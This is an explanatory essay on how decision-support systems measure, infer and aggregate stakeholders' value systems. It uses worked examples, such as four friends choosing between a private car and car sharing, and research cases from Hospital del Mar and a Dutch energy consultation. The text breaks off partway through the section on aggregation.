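# Value alignment in decision-support systems when stakeholders' values differ

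## What is a value system, and what does it mean for advice to align with one?

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends options while people make the final choice. A hospital may use one to compare treatments for a patient, and a ministry may use one to compare energy plans. Such a system is value-aligned when its advice agrees with the values of its stakeholders, meaning any person, group or organisation that the decision affects or that has a claim to be heard in it. In the hospital, they include the patient, the family, the doctors and the managers responsible for the budget. Stakeholders often disagree, so advice that agrees with one stakeholder's values may go against another's.

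A value is a general standard, such as safety or self-determination, by which people judge options as better or worse. Safety applies to cars, surgery and power stations, whereas a wish to drive to the coast on Saturday is a preference about one trip. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, compare ten definitions, most of them from social psychology. The definitions differ on whether values are beliefs, principles or convictions, but they largely agree that values guide behaviour by marking some outcomes or actions as desirable, and that both individuals and groups hold them. One of the ten, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, adds that people order their values by importance. On that view, two people with the same values can choose differently because they rank them differently.

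### The four parts of a value system

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) defines a value system as a set of values, a set of options, and one stakeholder's interpretations and priorities. An interpretation is a judgement, rated on a fixed scale, of how far an option promotes or demotes a value. The interpretations form a table with a row for each option and a column for each value. Priorities are numerical weights that express the relative importance of the values. The weights add up to 1 and each is strictly between 0 and 1, so a stakeholder cannot ignore any value entirely or give one value all the weight.

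In their example, four friends must decide whether to travel by private car or car sharing. The friends agree that the values that matter are power, tradition and safety, and each friend rates both options under each value from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Friend 2 rates the private car 6 for power and car sharing 2, because people who share a car cannot always choose where it goes. Friend 2 considers sharing more traditional, being used to carpooling, and safer, having little faith in their own driving.

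The last two columns below give each option's weighted sum, the usual score in multi-criteria decision making. It is the total of the option's ratings, each multiplied by the weight of its value. For friend 2, the car scores 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6, and sharing scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4.

| Friend | Ratings of the car (power, tradition, safety) | Ratings of sharing | Weights | Car | Sharing |
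|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Friends 1 and 4 disagree completely because they interpret what a car does for power, tradition and safety differently, not because their priorities differ. Friend 1 rates the car higher under every value, so the car wins under any weights, and the reverse is true for Friend 4. If the two swapped weights, neither score would change.

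Friend 2's preference, by contrast, depends on how much weight power gets. In friend 2's ratings, the car leads sharing by 4 points on power and trails it by 2 points each on tradition and safety. Because the weights sum to 1, the car's overall lead is 6 times the weight of power, minus 2, so the car wins when power gets more than a third of the weight. With friend 3's priorities, which give power 0.5, friend 2 would score the car 4.5 and sharing 3.5 and would want to drive. A system needs the friends' ratings to detect the dispute between friends 1 and 4, and their priorities to determine which option friend 2 wants.

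The weighted sum assumes that a good rating under one value can make up for a bad rating under another, and that a point of safety is the same sort of thing as a point of tradition, so the two can be added. Many researchers accept these assumptions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and finds that most proposals judge an action by its outcomes and treat each value as a different perspective on how good the action is. The paper itself models each agent's value system as a weighted sum. The scores also don't justify comparisons between people. Friend 1's margin of 6 points and friend 2's margin of 0.8 may differ because one friend cares more strongly, or only because one uses the ends of the scale more freely.

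### Rankings, ties, gaps and weights

A value system can express priorities as weights or as a complete ranking, which places each value above or below every other. When Osman and d'Inverno discussed medical values with three doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, all three gave the same complete ranking: justice first, then non-maleficence (not causing harm), then autonomy (respect for the patient's capacity to decide), and last beneficence (providing benefit and preventing harm). A ranking with ties also compares every pair of values but lets two share a place. In a partial order, some pairs are not compared.

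A system can go wrong if it confuses a tie between two values with a missing comparison. Suppose a traveller ranks power above safety. If safety ties with tradition, power must also rank above tradition. But if the traveller has never compared safety with tradition, or finds them incomparable, the system can't infer from this how power compares with tradition.

The doctors ranked four values that come from principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Principlism itself puts the four in no fixed order, as Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues explain in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*. Under principlism, a clinician should respect all four as far as possible and weigh them case by case when they conflict. For example, an urgent operation benefits a seriously ill patient but also causes short-term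 harm and carries risk. If the risk is low enough and the benefit almost certain, the clinician should put beneficence ahead of non-maleficence for that patient. With a riskier operation, the priority may be reversed.

Numerical weights contain more information than a ranking because they also specify how much more one value counts than another. Osman and d'Inverno observe that people may find it more natural to give a partial order than numbers, and that software can easily translate the order into numbers afterwards. But whoever chooses the numbers can decide the outcome. For example, two sets of weights can both fit a ranking of safety first, power second and tradition third, yet give different results with friend 2's ratings. With weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the car wins by 4.2 to 3.8. With weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, sharing wins by 4.25 to 3.75.

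The range of the weights also determines whether people can express opposition to a value, and how strongly. Schwartz, whose theory of basic values much of this research draws on, asked people to rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives from −1 (opposed to the value) to 7. Osman and d'Inverno use a range from −1 to 1 in their example, so that people can oppose a value to different degrees. The weights in the four-friends example are all positive, so a fifth friend who opposed tradition could not express that.

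As a first definition, advice aligns with a stakeholder's value system to the degree that it ranks the options as that value system does. A recommendation to share the car aligns with the value systems of friends 2, 3 and 4, but not with friend 1's.

### Alignment as a change in future states

Giving ratings like those of the four friends requires already knowing where each option leads. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) models these consequences explicitly. It describes the world as a set of states and a set of actions that move it from one state to another. A value consists of preferences over states. For a given person and value, the number Prf(s, s′) expresses how much the person prefers state s′ to state s by the standard of that value. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning indifference.

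Their measure applies to norms, meaning rules that govern behaviour. A norm changes where actions lead. Without taxes, a payday takes a worker from having x to having x plus the salary. Under a 20 per cent income tax the same payday leads to x plus 0.8 times the salary, which is a different state. To find out how well a norm aligns with a value, one lists the paths, or sequences of steps, that are possible once the norm applies, and takes the average change in preference per step:

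*Alignment of norm n with value v = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step s → s′ of every path) ÷ (total number of steps in all the paths)*

A positive result means that under the norm the world tends to move towards states the person prefers, and a negative result means that it tends to move away from them. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues randomly sample paths of a fixed length.

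They try the measure on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The value under study is equality, and there are three candidate norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third on every gain, and a rising tax that takes nothing from gains of 0 or 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. One of the preference functions they consider measures inequality as the difference between the players' accumulated gains divided by the larger of the two, and ranks states with less inequality higher.

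In a two-round example, A always cooperates and B can cooperate or defect. We count the opening state, in which nobody has anything, as equal. There are four two-step paths, because B can defect in neither round, only the first, only the second, or both.

| Norm | B never defects | B defects once (two paths) | B defects twice | Alignment with equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 12 and 12, gap 0 | 6 and 15, gap 0.60 | 0 and 18, gap 1 | −0.275 |
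| Flat tax | 8 and 8, gap 0 | 4 and 10, gap 0.60 | 0 and 12, gap 1 | −0.275 |
| Rising tax | 6 and 6, gap 0 | 3 and 7, gap 0.57 | 0 and 8, gap 1 | −0.268 |

Without tax, the final gaps add up to 0 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 1 = 2.2. Equality falls by that total over eight steps, an average change of −2.2 ÷ 8 = −0.275 per step. The flat tax reduces both players' gains in proportion and leaves the gap unchanged, while the rising tax narrows it slightly. Sierra and colleagues used ten rounds and 20,000 sampled paths and obtained the same ranking for these players, with the rising tax first and the other two norms tied.

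They then changed what player A means by equality. Under the last of their four preference functions, A prefers states with a higher personal gain whatever happens to equality, so A values equality in name only. This reversed the ranking, putting no tax first, the flat tax second and the rising tax last, although the norms and the players' behaviour had not changed. In this model, alignment is always relative to a particular person, and two people who use the same word for a value can get opposite advice from the same formula.

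The measure gives equal weight to every path and every step, which amounts to assuming that B is equally likely to cooperate or defect in each round. Sierra and colleagues call this a simplification and leave better weightings to future work. If B defected in only one round out of ten, the alignment of the untaxed game with equality would rise from −0.275 to about −0.059, and the choice of tax would hardly matter. Averaging can also hide what happens along a path. When the gap is the measure of inequality, the intermediate changes cancel out and only the first and last states count, so a path that passed through extreme inequality and recovered would score the same as one on which nothing changed. Sierra and colleagues suggest that the variance in preferences might matter for this reason, since some people would prefer steady improvement.

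Advice fits the same scheme if we treat following a recommendation as following a norm. A clinical protocol, a written set of steps that a hospital recommends for a given situation, is already close to a norm.

### From an abstract value to something a machine can check

Sierra and colleagues require that a preference between two states depend on how far each state satisfies the properties relevant to the value, such as equal pay for women and men, but they do not say how to find those properties. Osman and d'Inverno add this part by representing a value as a taxonomy, a diagram that starts with an abstract concept at the top and branches down into more specific ones. A branch may end in a property, a condition that a computer can check against the state of the world. Every concept and property can also have a number for its importance. To keep the numbers consistent, a concept's importance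 must be an average of the importance of the concepts or properties directly below it.

The running example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take: nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering it. The app's developers later discussed it with a community that supports older people, where this reading was useless because the older members were supposed to ask freely. Fairness in that community meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy includes both readings, on separate branches under the same heading. The second community sets the importance of the give-and-take properties to 0 and that of the even workload to 0.9. In terms of the four-part definition, both communities hold the value of fairness, and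 the taxonomy shows exactly where their interpretations of it differ.

To compute alignment, Osman and d'Inverno multiply how far behaviour satisfies each property by the importance of that property, and take the average:

*Alignment = (sum of importance × satisfaction over all properties) ÷ (number of properties)*

In one worked example, a community satisfies balanced give and take to degree 0.5 and an even workload to degree 0.9. Balanced give and take has importance 1, and an even workload has importance 0.5. Multiplying each degree by its importance and dividing the sum by the number of properties gives an alignment of (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475.

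The score divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, so even perfect behaviour can score differently for different stakeholders. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75 here, but 1 for someone who gave both properties importance 1. A lower score can therefore mean either worse alignment or only a stakeholder who attaches less importance to the properties. Dividing by the total importance would remove this ambiguity for positive weights and would change the 0.475 to about 0.63.

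A system can also go wrong unnoticed when a property is misstated. Osman and d'Inverno write the condition for balanced give and take as requests divided by offers being greater than 1, and they repeat it in the shorter *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024). A member who constantly asks and rarely offers would pass that test, although Osman and d'Inverno clearly intend the opposite. A programmer who copied the formula would build an app that rewards the greed the single parents wanted to prevent and still labels it "fairness" in its reports.

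In the model, a property can refer to the action itself as well as to its outcomes, so a stakeholder who believes in strict duties, for example that lying is never acceptable, can express them. Doctors have such duties, and Osman, Sierra and colleagues have been working with doctors on the model's main application.

### Doctors and their values at Hospital del Mar

Hospital del Mar classifies patients by how intensively its staff should treat them. At level 1 they use every means of prolonging life, and at level 5 they give only comfort care to a patient who is dying. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues propose a tool to work alongside this scale. A doctor enters the actions under consideration, and the tool reports how much each action promotes or demotes each value. The doctors supplied seven values: the four of principlism, cost efficiency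 on behalf of the hospital, and pain control and quality of life on behalf of the patient.

The records the tool is to learn from show what such a report might contain. In one case, the patient was 73, had a complex chronic disease and was expected to live less than six months. The assigned level was 4, meaning symptom control and palliative care. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to improve comfort, although the record classes the procedure as not useful and outside the assigned level. The doctors who analysed the case judged that the procedure promoted autonomy, beneficence, pain control and quality of life, but demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency.

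It is unclear whether that decision aligned with the doctors' values. A simple count gives four values for the catheter and three against, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the basic values and the patient values overlap, so the count may include the same benefit twice. According to the ranking that the three doctors gave Osman and d'Inverno, the procedure demoted the two most important values of medicine and promoted the two least important. If a higher value always took precedence, the catheter should not have been inserted, yet a doctor at the same hospital inserted it. A list of promoted and demoted values cannot show whether the ranking states a general tendency that doctors set aside in particular cases, as principlism would lead one to expect, or whether this doctor has different priorities from the other three.

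Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave that judgement to the medical staff. Their tool is meant to report degrees of alignment without saying what is right or wrong, and the doctor decides how important each value is. *Medical Protocols*, a web page from VALAWAI, the European research project on value-aware AI that partly funds the work, instead describes the same tool as listing which actions it recommends, which it does not, and why. Reporting how an action bears on seven values requires only interpretations of those values, but recommending one action over another usually also requires someone to supply priorities among them.

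Even obtaining the interpretations has taken a lot of work. In *User Study Design*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that several months of intensive discussion with three doctors, in 2023 and 2024, led to equations for two of the four principles, beneficence and non-maleficence. The equations add up the changes in the patient's condition from before an action to after it, on criteria such as frailty, pain and expected survival. The exact function for each criterion still needed further study. The doctors agreed on three rules for autonomy: inform the patient about the treatment unless the patient prefers not to know, respect the patient's wishes, and do not coerce or persuade. How to combine these rules remained undecided. The discussions produced no clear rules for justice, which the doctors had ranked first. The team has since designed a questionnaire to collect the views of many more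 doctors and nurses.

The team later tried to do without priorities. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that estimates from labelled cases how well each possible action aligns with each of the four principles. It then discards any action if another does at least as well on all four principles and better on at least one. The doctor chooses among the remaining actions, which economists call the Pareto front. Applied to the four friends, this test would select the car for friend 1 and car sharing for friends 3 and 4, without weights. It would keep both options for friend 2, since the car is better for power and sharing is better for tradition and safety.

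Hard cases tend to look like friend 2's, where the procedure narrows the options but doesn't choose among them. When the algorithm writes a whole protocol, it makes one action from the front obligatory for each type of patient. That choice reflects somebody's priorities, even if nobody has written them down. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave the algorithm's effect on Hospital del Mar's protocols to future work. In the medical part of the project, data collection and focus groups had only begun in the period up to March 2025, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project's progress. There is no evidence yet on whether such a report changes or improves doctors' decisions.

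### Several reasonable value systems

Every measure so far assumes a single value system. Sierra and colleagues' formula averages one person's preferences, and Osman and d'Inverno's uses one set of importance numbers. If a patient and a doctor enter different numbers, each formula returns two answers, and neither formula includes a rule for choosing between them.

The disagreement need not come from ignorance or bad faith. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses clinical cases written so that accepted guidelines give no definitive answer. Each case offers two choices that differ in how they affect the four medical values. For example, one may promote autonomy and the other beneficence, or each may violate a different value. Two competent doctors can agree on every fact in such a case, and on which values each choice promotes, and still choose differently because they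 weigh the values differently, so more data about the patient would not resolve their disagreement.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central challenge of alignment is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their widely varying moral beliefs, rather than to discover which moral principles are true and align the machine with those. He looked for such principles by considering fair ways to choose them. Combining the value systems into one, for instance by averaging the weights, would still have to meet Gabriel's standard. Three of the four friends would rather share a car, but friend 1 rated sharing at the bottom of the scale on every count. A recommendation to share therefore needs a reason that friend 1 could accept, and being outnumbered may not be enough.

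## How can a system find out what each stakeholder values?

The four friends choosing between a car and car sharing had already written down their ratings and weights. Most people have never done this, so a system has to work out what they value from what they do and say. *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls this value inference. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, by the same researchers, divides it into three steps. The system first identifies the values that matter to the decision, using people's choices and the reasons they give. It then estimates how each person prioritises those values, and finally combines the individual priorities into a collective result.

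For the second step, psychologists usually rely on questionnaires such as Schwartz's. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) note in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* that critics find these incomplete and insensitive to context. For example, a person who rates nature highly in general may still accept wind turbines near the village. The alternative is to infer a person's values from a real decision.

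### The energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents what they found important for future energy policy. Earlier sustainable energy projects had met public resistance, and the municipality wanted residents to help shape the policy this time. The 1,376 participants each had 100 points to divide among six options, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens:

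1. The municipality takes the lead and takes the work off residents' hands.
2. Residents do it themselves.
3. The market determines what happens.
4. A small number of places generate energy on a large scale.
5. The area invests in storage and becomes the battery of the Netherlands.
6. The area becomes a major energy supplier.

Participants could then explain in writing why they had given points to an option. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 explained at least one choice, writing 3,229 explanations in total.

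Four annotators drew the list of values from these texts. After learning some theory about values, they marked every keyword that seemed to express one and agreed on a list of 18. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers used only the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (clarity about who takes charge), cooperation, and self-determination (residents making and carrying out their own energy decisions). A resident who cared most about one of the other 13 values therefore gets a ranking that omits it. The texts also lack objections, because residents explained only the options they supported. Someone who gave large-scale generation no points because it would spoil the view had nowhere to say so.

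### From points to a ranking

In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues proposed ways to turn this material into a ranking of the five values for each resident. They start with the same table for every resident, which shows which values are relevant to which options. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option mention it. A resident's score for a value is the total number of points the resident gave to the options for which that value is relevant.

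In an example from Liscio and colleagues, a resident gives the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. The value "nature and landscape" is relevant to every option except the market, so it scores 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. The third column below gives all five scores, and the last two columns show the effect of two corrections explained later.

| Value | Relevant options | Score from points alone | After comparing explanations | After comparing points with explanations |
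|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 to 6 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

The scores from points alone give little information about this resident. All five values are relevant to options 1 and 2, so the 70 points the resident gave them raise every score equally, and the other 30 points determine the order. A resident who gave all 100 points to the municipality and one who gave all 100 to the residents' own initiative would both get a five-way tie, although they want nearly opposite things. Cost-effectiveness comes first or joint first for everyone because it is relevant to every option. Leadership can never score higher than cooperation because every option relevant to leadership is also relevant to cooperation.

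The written explanations can reveal differences between residents that the points don't, but sometimes they contradict the points. When that happens, Siebert and colleagues give more weight to what people say than to what they choose. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deliberating. In their example, Alice values online privacy but may still post a photo of her conference talk because she wants recognition more on that occasion. If she never treats privacy as a reason when deliberating, though, she probably doesn't value it.

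They use the explanations in three ways. Suppose the resident in the example mentions only leadership when explaining the points for option 1 and only self-determination for option 2, and writes nothing else.

The method first looks for conflicts between explanations. The text about option 1 suggests that leadership matters more than self-determination, and the text about option 2 suggests the reverse. The method resolves this by counting a value only for options where the resident mentioned it. It deletes self-determination from option 1 and leadership from option 2, which lowers both scores to 40.

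Next, the method checks for conflicts between the ranking and the explanations. Cost-effectiveness, nature and cooperation rank above leadership, yet the resident never mentioned them. The method therefore treats them as irrelevant to this resident's choice of option 1 and removes them from that option. It also removes them from option 2, where they rank above self-determination. Cost-effectiveness now counts only for options 3 and 4, so its score falls from 100 to 30. Leadership and self-determination move from the lower end of the ranking to the top.

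Finally, if two values are tied and the explanations mention only one of them, the method ranks that one higher. Here the resident mentioned both leadership and self-determination, so they stay tied at 40. The paper's example applies this rule to the original scores, where leadership and cooperation both have 80. If the resident mentions cooperation but not leadership, cooperation ranks higher.

These corrections infer a lot from what people leave unsaid. The resident wrote about two options and named one value each time, and on that basis cost-effectiveness lost 70 points. People may leave out a consideration because it seems obvious or because they're in a hurry, and they may give a respectable reason for a choice they made on instinct. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that most moral judgements come from intuition rather than reasoning. Liscio and colleagues respond that they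 aren't modelling how individuals reach moral decisions, and that they treat valuing as a deliberative process to support public participation and make it legitimate. That is a reasonable aim for a consultation, but the method then ranks the reasons people give in public, which may differ from the values that motivated them.

### How well do the estimates match human judgement?

To test the methods, the researchers chose pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. Two evaluators who knew the consultation read residents' points and explanations and judged which value in a pair mattered more to each resident. They could also call the values equal or answer "I do not know". They made 1,047 comparisons, of which 766 remained after the researchers removed the "I do not know" answers.

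Both evaluators judged the same pair for the same resident in 269 cases and agreed in only 122 (45 per cent). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.247. On the 122 agreed comparisons, the three corrections applied in sequence matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the points alone did. The 2022 paper by Siebert and colleagues had reported 3.31 times. That paper's table counted cooperation as relevant to option 4, although only 17 explanations mentioned it there and 20 were required.

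A much simpler method, which ignores the points and counts how often a resident mentions each value, did almost as well as the full sequence. Correcting conflicts between explanations, when used alone, did slightly worse than the points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using what people wrote, which the test was bound to favour because the evaluators had read the same texts. The test shows that the methods can imitate an informed reader, but nobody asked the residents whether the rankings matched their values. For the 500 participants who gave no explanation, a system can use only the points.

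Liscio and colleagues agree that consulting the participants would be best, and they propose a way to decide whom to ask first. A language model labels the values in each explanation. The system ranks each person's values twice, once from points and once from explanations, and consults the people whose two rankings differ most to check the labels on their explanations. The researchers simulated the participants' answers with the annotators' labels. Choosing people this way worked no better than choosing them at random.

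One likely reason is that almost everyone looked inconsistent. The average distance between a person's two rankings was 8, on a scale from 0 to 20 for five values. Reversing four of the ten pairs of values would produce that distance. The procedure also tended to start with people who had written very little, because a ranking based on one short text consists mostly of ties and so differs greatly from the ranking based on points.

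### Learning a value system from behaviour

Few decisions come with written explanations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn value systems from behaviour and comparisons alone, in settings that involve a sequence of actions. Their system first learns what each value means in the setting, which they call its grounding, and then learns how much weight each agent gives to each value. They assume that everyone shares the same grounding, which fits people who differ only in their weights but not people like friends 1 and 4, who interpret the same values in opposite ways.

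The running example compares a city route with a highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency, which reflects travel time, and −2.0 for sustainability, which reflects fuel use. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. This driver takes the highway despite caring more about time, because it saves enough fuel to outweigh the longer trip.

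To learn the grounding, the system needs experts who compare pairs of routes by the standard of one value. For each pair they give a number y between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly they favour the first route, with 0.5 meaning that the routes are equal. The system relates y to each route's alignment score A through the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of comparisons:

*y = exp(A of first route) ÷ (exp(A of first route) + exp(A of second route))*

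y is about 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability when the city route comes first. A neural network assigns a score to every step of a route, adds up the scores and predicts y. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the experts' numbers.

To learn the weights, the system uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. The algorithm starts with an initial set of weights and computes how an agent with those weights would behave. It then compares how often that agent and the observed agent take each action in each situation, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats the process with the new weights.

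Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise chooses among seven actions, such as evacuating people or containing the fire. It has to balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible whatever the risk). In Roadworld, drivers cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network and balance sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

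The learned groundings ranked two random paths correctly in more than 98 per cent of cases in Firefighters and in every case in Roadworld. In Firefighters, the algorithm also recovered the agents' weights to within about 0.002.

In Roadworld, the algorithm reproduced the drivers' routes but often got the weights they gave each value wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the algorithm returned 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency. Both sets of weights lead to the same routes because the roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel. A navigation app could use either set, but a planner who took the learned weights for the driver's values would wrongly conclude that this driver cares about the environment. That mistake would matter as soon as a new policy made the fast roads the polluting ones.

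The test conditions were favourable because the simulated agents acted only on their weights, and the algorithm had access to each agent's full policy (the complete rule by which it acts) when learning those weights. A real system would have only a sample of trips. The team has tried a similar method on real one-off choices, including to learn the value systems of whole groups, but not yet on real sequences of decisions.

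### What a choice leaves open

A single choice reveals little about a driver's values, even if the driver is perfectly rational. With the route scores above, the highway is the best choice whenever efficiency has less than about 73 per cent of the weight, so a driver who takes it might care mostly about time or not care about it at all. More choices narrow the range of possible weights, but Roadworld shows that they may not identify a single weight when two values usually favour the same option.

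People also make mistakes. A driver on a slow road may value comfort, or may have misjudged the traffic. Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it, so a system has to assume something about one to infer the other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that agents are rational, while Siebert and colleagues assume that people state the reasons that moved them. Each assumption fails for some people, but asking for reasons gives a system evidence that choices can't provide. For example, a household may have bought solar panels to help the climate, to save money, for both reasons or for neither, and the purchase alone doesn't show which.

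### When a person is torn

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has a definite value system to discover. Flanigan and Si (2026) question this assumption in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They study a common way of learning how people want an automated rule to decide, such as a rule for allocating kidneys. The researcher describes a case, asks which of two outcomes the person prefers, and requires an answer. A program then finds the weights that best explain the person's answers to many such questions. Flanigan and Si argue that this method can go wrong in two ways when a person judges the rule by several standards at once.

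Some standards apply to the rule as a whole and give no answer in a single case. Suppose that a rule must give each of two identical goods to either Ann or Ben, and that an egalitarian wants each person to get one. The egalitarian would give the first good to Ann if Ben gets the second, and to Ben if Ann gets the second. Across all the ways the rule might allocate the second good, the egalitarian reasons for choosing Ann and for choosing Ben cancel out exactly. If Ann is the egalitarian's relative and family also counts a little, that small preference decides every answer, and the program concludes that family is all this person cares about.

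The program will therefore recommend giving both goods to Ann. If the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1, that rule scores 0.10 by their own standards, whereas giving Ann and Ben one good each would score 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can reveal the weight of a standard whose reasons always cancel in this way. The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every possibility for the rest of the rule. Someone who assumed that Ben would get the second good would choose Ann for the sake of equality, but the program would still classify the answer as favouritism.

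The other problem arises when a person has strong reasons on both sides. In the car example, friend 2's weights make the car's advantage in power worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and sharing's advantages in tradition and safety worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. A weighted sum keeps only the difference of 0.8, but Flanigan and Si keep both numbers. A person is indifferent if the total of the two is small, and torn if the total is large but the difference is a small fraction of it. For friend 2 the difference is a third of the total, so whether friend 2 is torn depends on how large a lead this friend needs to feel sure.

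There is some evidence that people do feel torn. Flanigan and Si analysed 20 interviews from an earlier study in which participants talked through three choices between kidney patients. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, appeared in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in 8 of them for at least two of the three choices. People often hedge when they think aloud, so 18 is probably an overestimate of how many faced a real conflict.

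Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when people who are torn or indifferent have to answer anyway. Some simulated people flipped a coin, some followed their most important value, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The estimated weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost on average only 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the difference between the best and worst available choices, but the worst single decision lost between 17 and 39 per cent.

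The simulated people's values were easier to learn when they could say they were undecided. In a setting with moderate indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though they resolved their indecision according to their true weights, apart from random noise. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. Letting people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. The benefit of allowing undecided answers depends on people reporting indecision honestly, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

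One could defend forced comparisons on the grounds that the average loss is small and that they resemble the real decision, since a kidney has to go to someone. Flanigan and Si do not want to abandon them either. But this defence only applies to people who are torn. The egalitarian in the example above may answer every question without hesitation, and the program will still get the rule wrong.

Flanigan and Si point out that the energy consultation avoids that problem because residents divided points among whole policies instead of judging isolated cases. The consultation is still open to their other objection. Siebert and colleagues add up the points for each value and rank all five values, but a tie can mean that the resident is torn, is indifferent or wrote too little. They recognise that some people may find values incomparable, but chose complete rankings as a first step because partial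 ones are hard to combine fairly.

Flanigan and Si suggest a remedy similar to the consultation's written explanations. A system would ask people to describe in their own words the standards the rule should meet, turn each standard into a formula, and use the formulas to interpret their answers to comparisons. Flanigan and Si have not yet tried this with real people, and turning words into formulas requires judgement. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that the rule should save the larger group as often as it can, or that a rule which ever fails to do so is unacceptable, and the person who wrote it may not know which they meant.

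## How can several value systems be combined into one?

Once a decision-support system has estimated each stakeholder's value system, it can combine them into a single collective one. Researchers call this step aggregation and its output a consensus value system, although the stakeholders need not have agreed to it. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) look for the value system as close as possible to all the individual ones. Most later work on the problem starts from their method.

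A consensus that is "as close as possible" to people's values can lie very near most people and far from a few, or at a moderate distance from everyone. In this method, a number, p, determines which kind results by setting how strongly large disagreements count.

### The distance formula

Lera-Leri and colleagues assume that all stakeholders consider the same values and the same options. That leaves interpretations and priorities to combine, and the method combines each separately with the same formula. For priorities in the form of a ranking, the distance between a consensus and the individual value systems is:

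*U = (sum of w × |R − S|^p over every stakeholder and every value)^(1/p)*

R is the position a stakeholder gives a value, S is that value's position in the consensus, and w is the stakeholder's social influence, which is 1 for everyone if all count equally. The computer searches for the positions S that minimize U. For interpretations, R and S are ratings in the table of options and values, and the sum runs over every cell.

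For any finite p, each cell adds its own terms to the sum, so the computer can find the best number for one cell without looking at the others. The problem then reduces to finding one number that represents a list of numbers. Abia Alonso (2025), in a master's thesis on aggregation, uses the list 5, 9, 10:

- With p = 1, the best number is the median, 9. Moving from 9 to 8 would bring the consensus one step closer to 5 but one step further from both 9 and 10.
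- With p = 2, it is the mean, 8.
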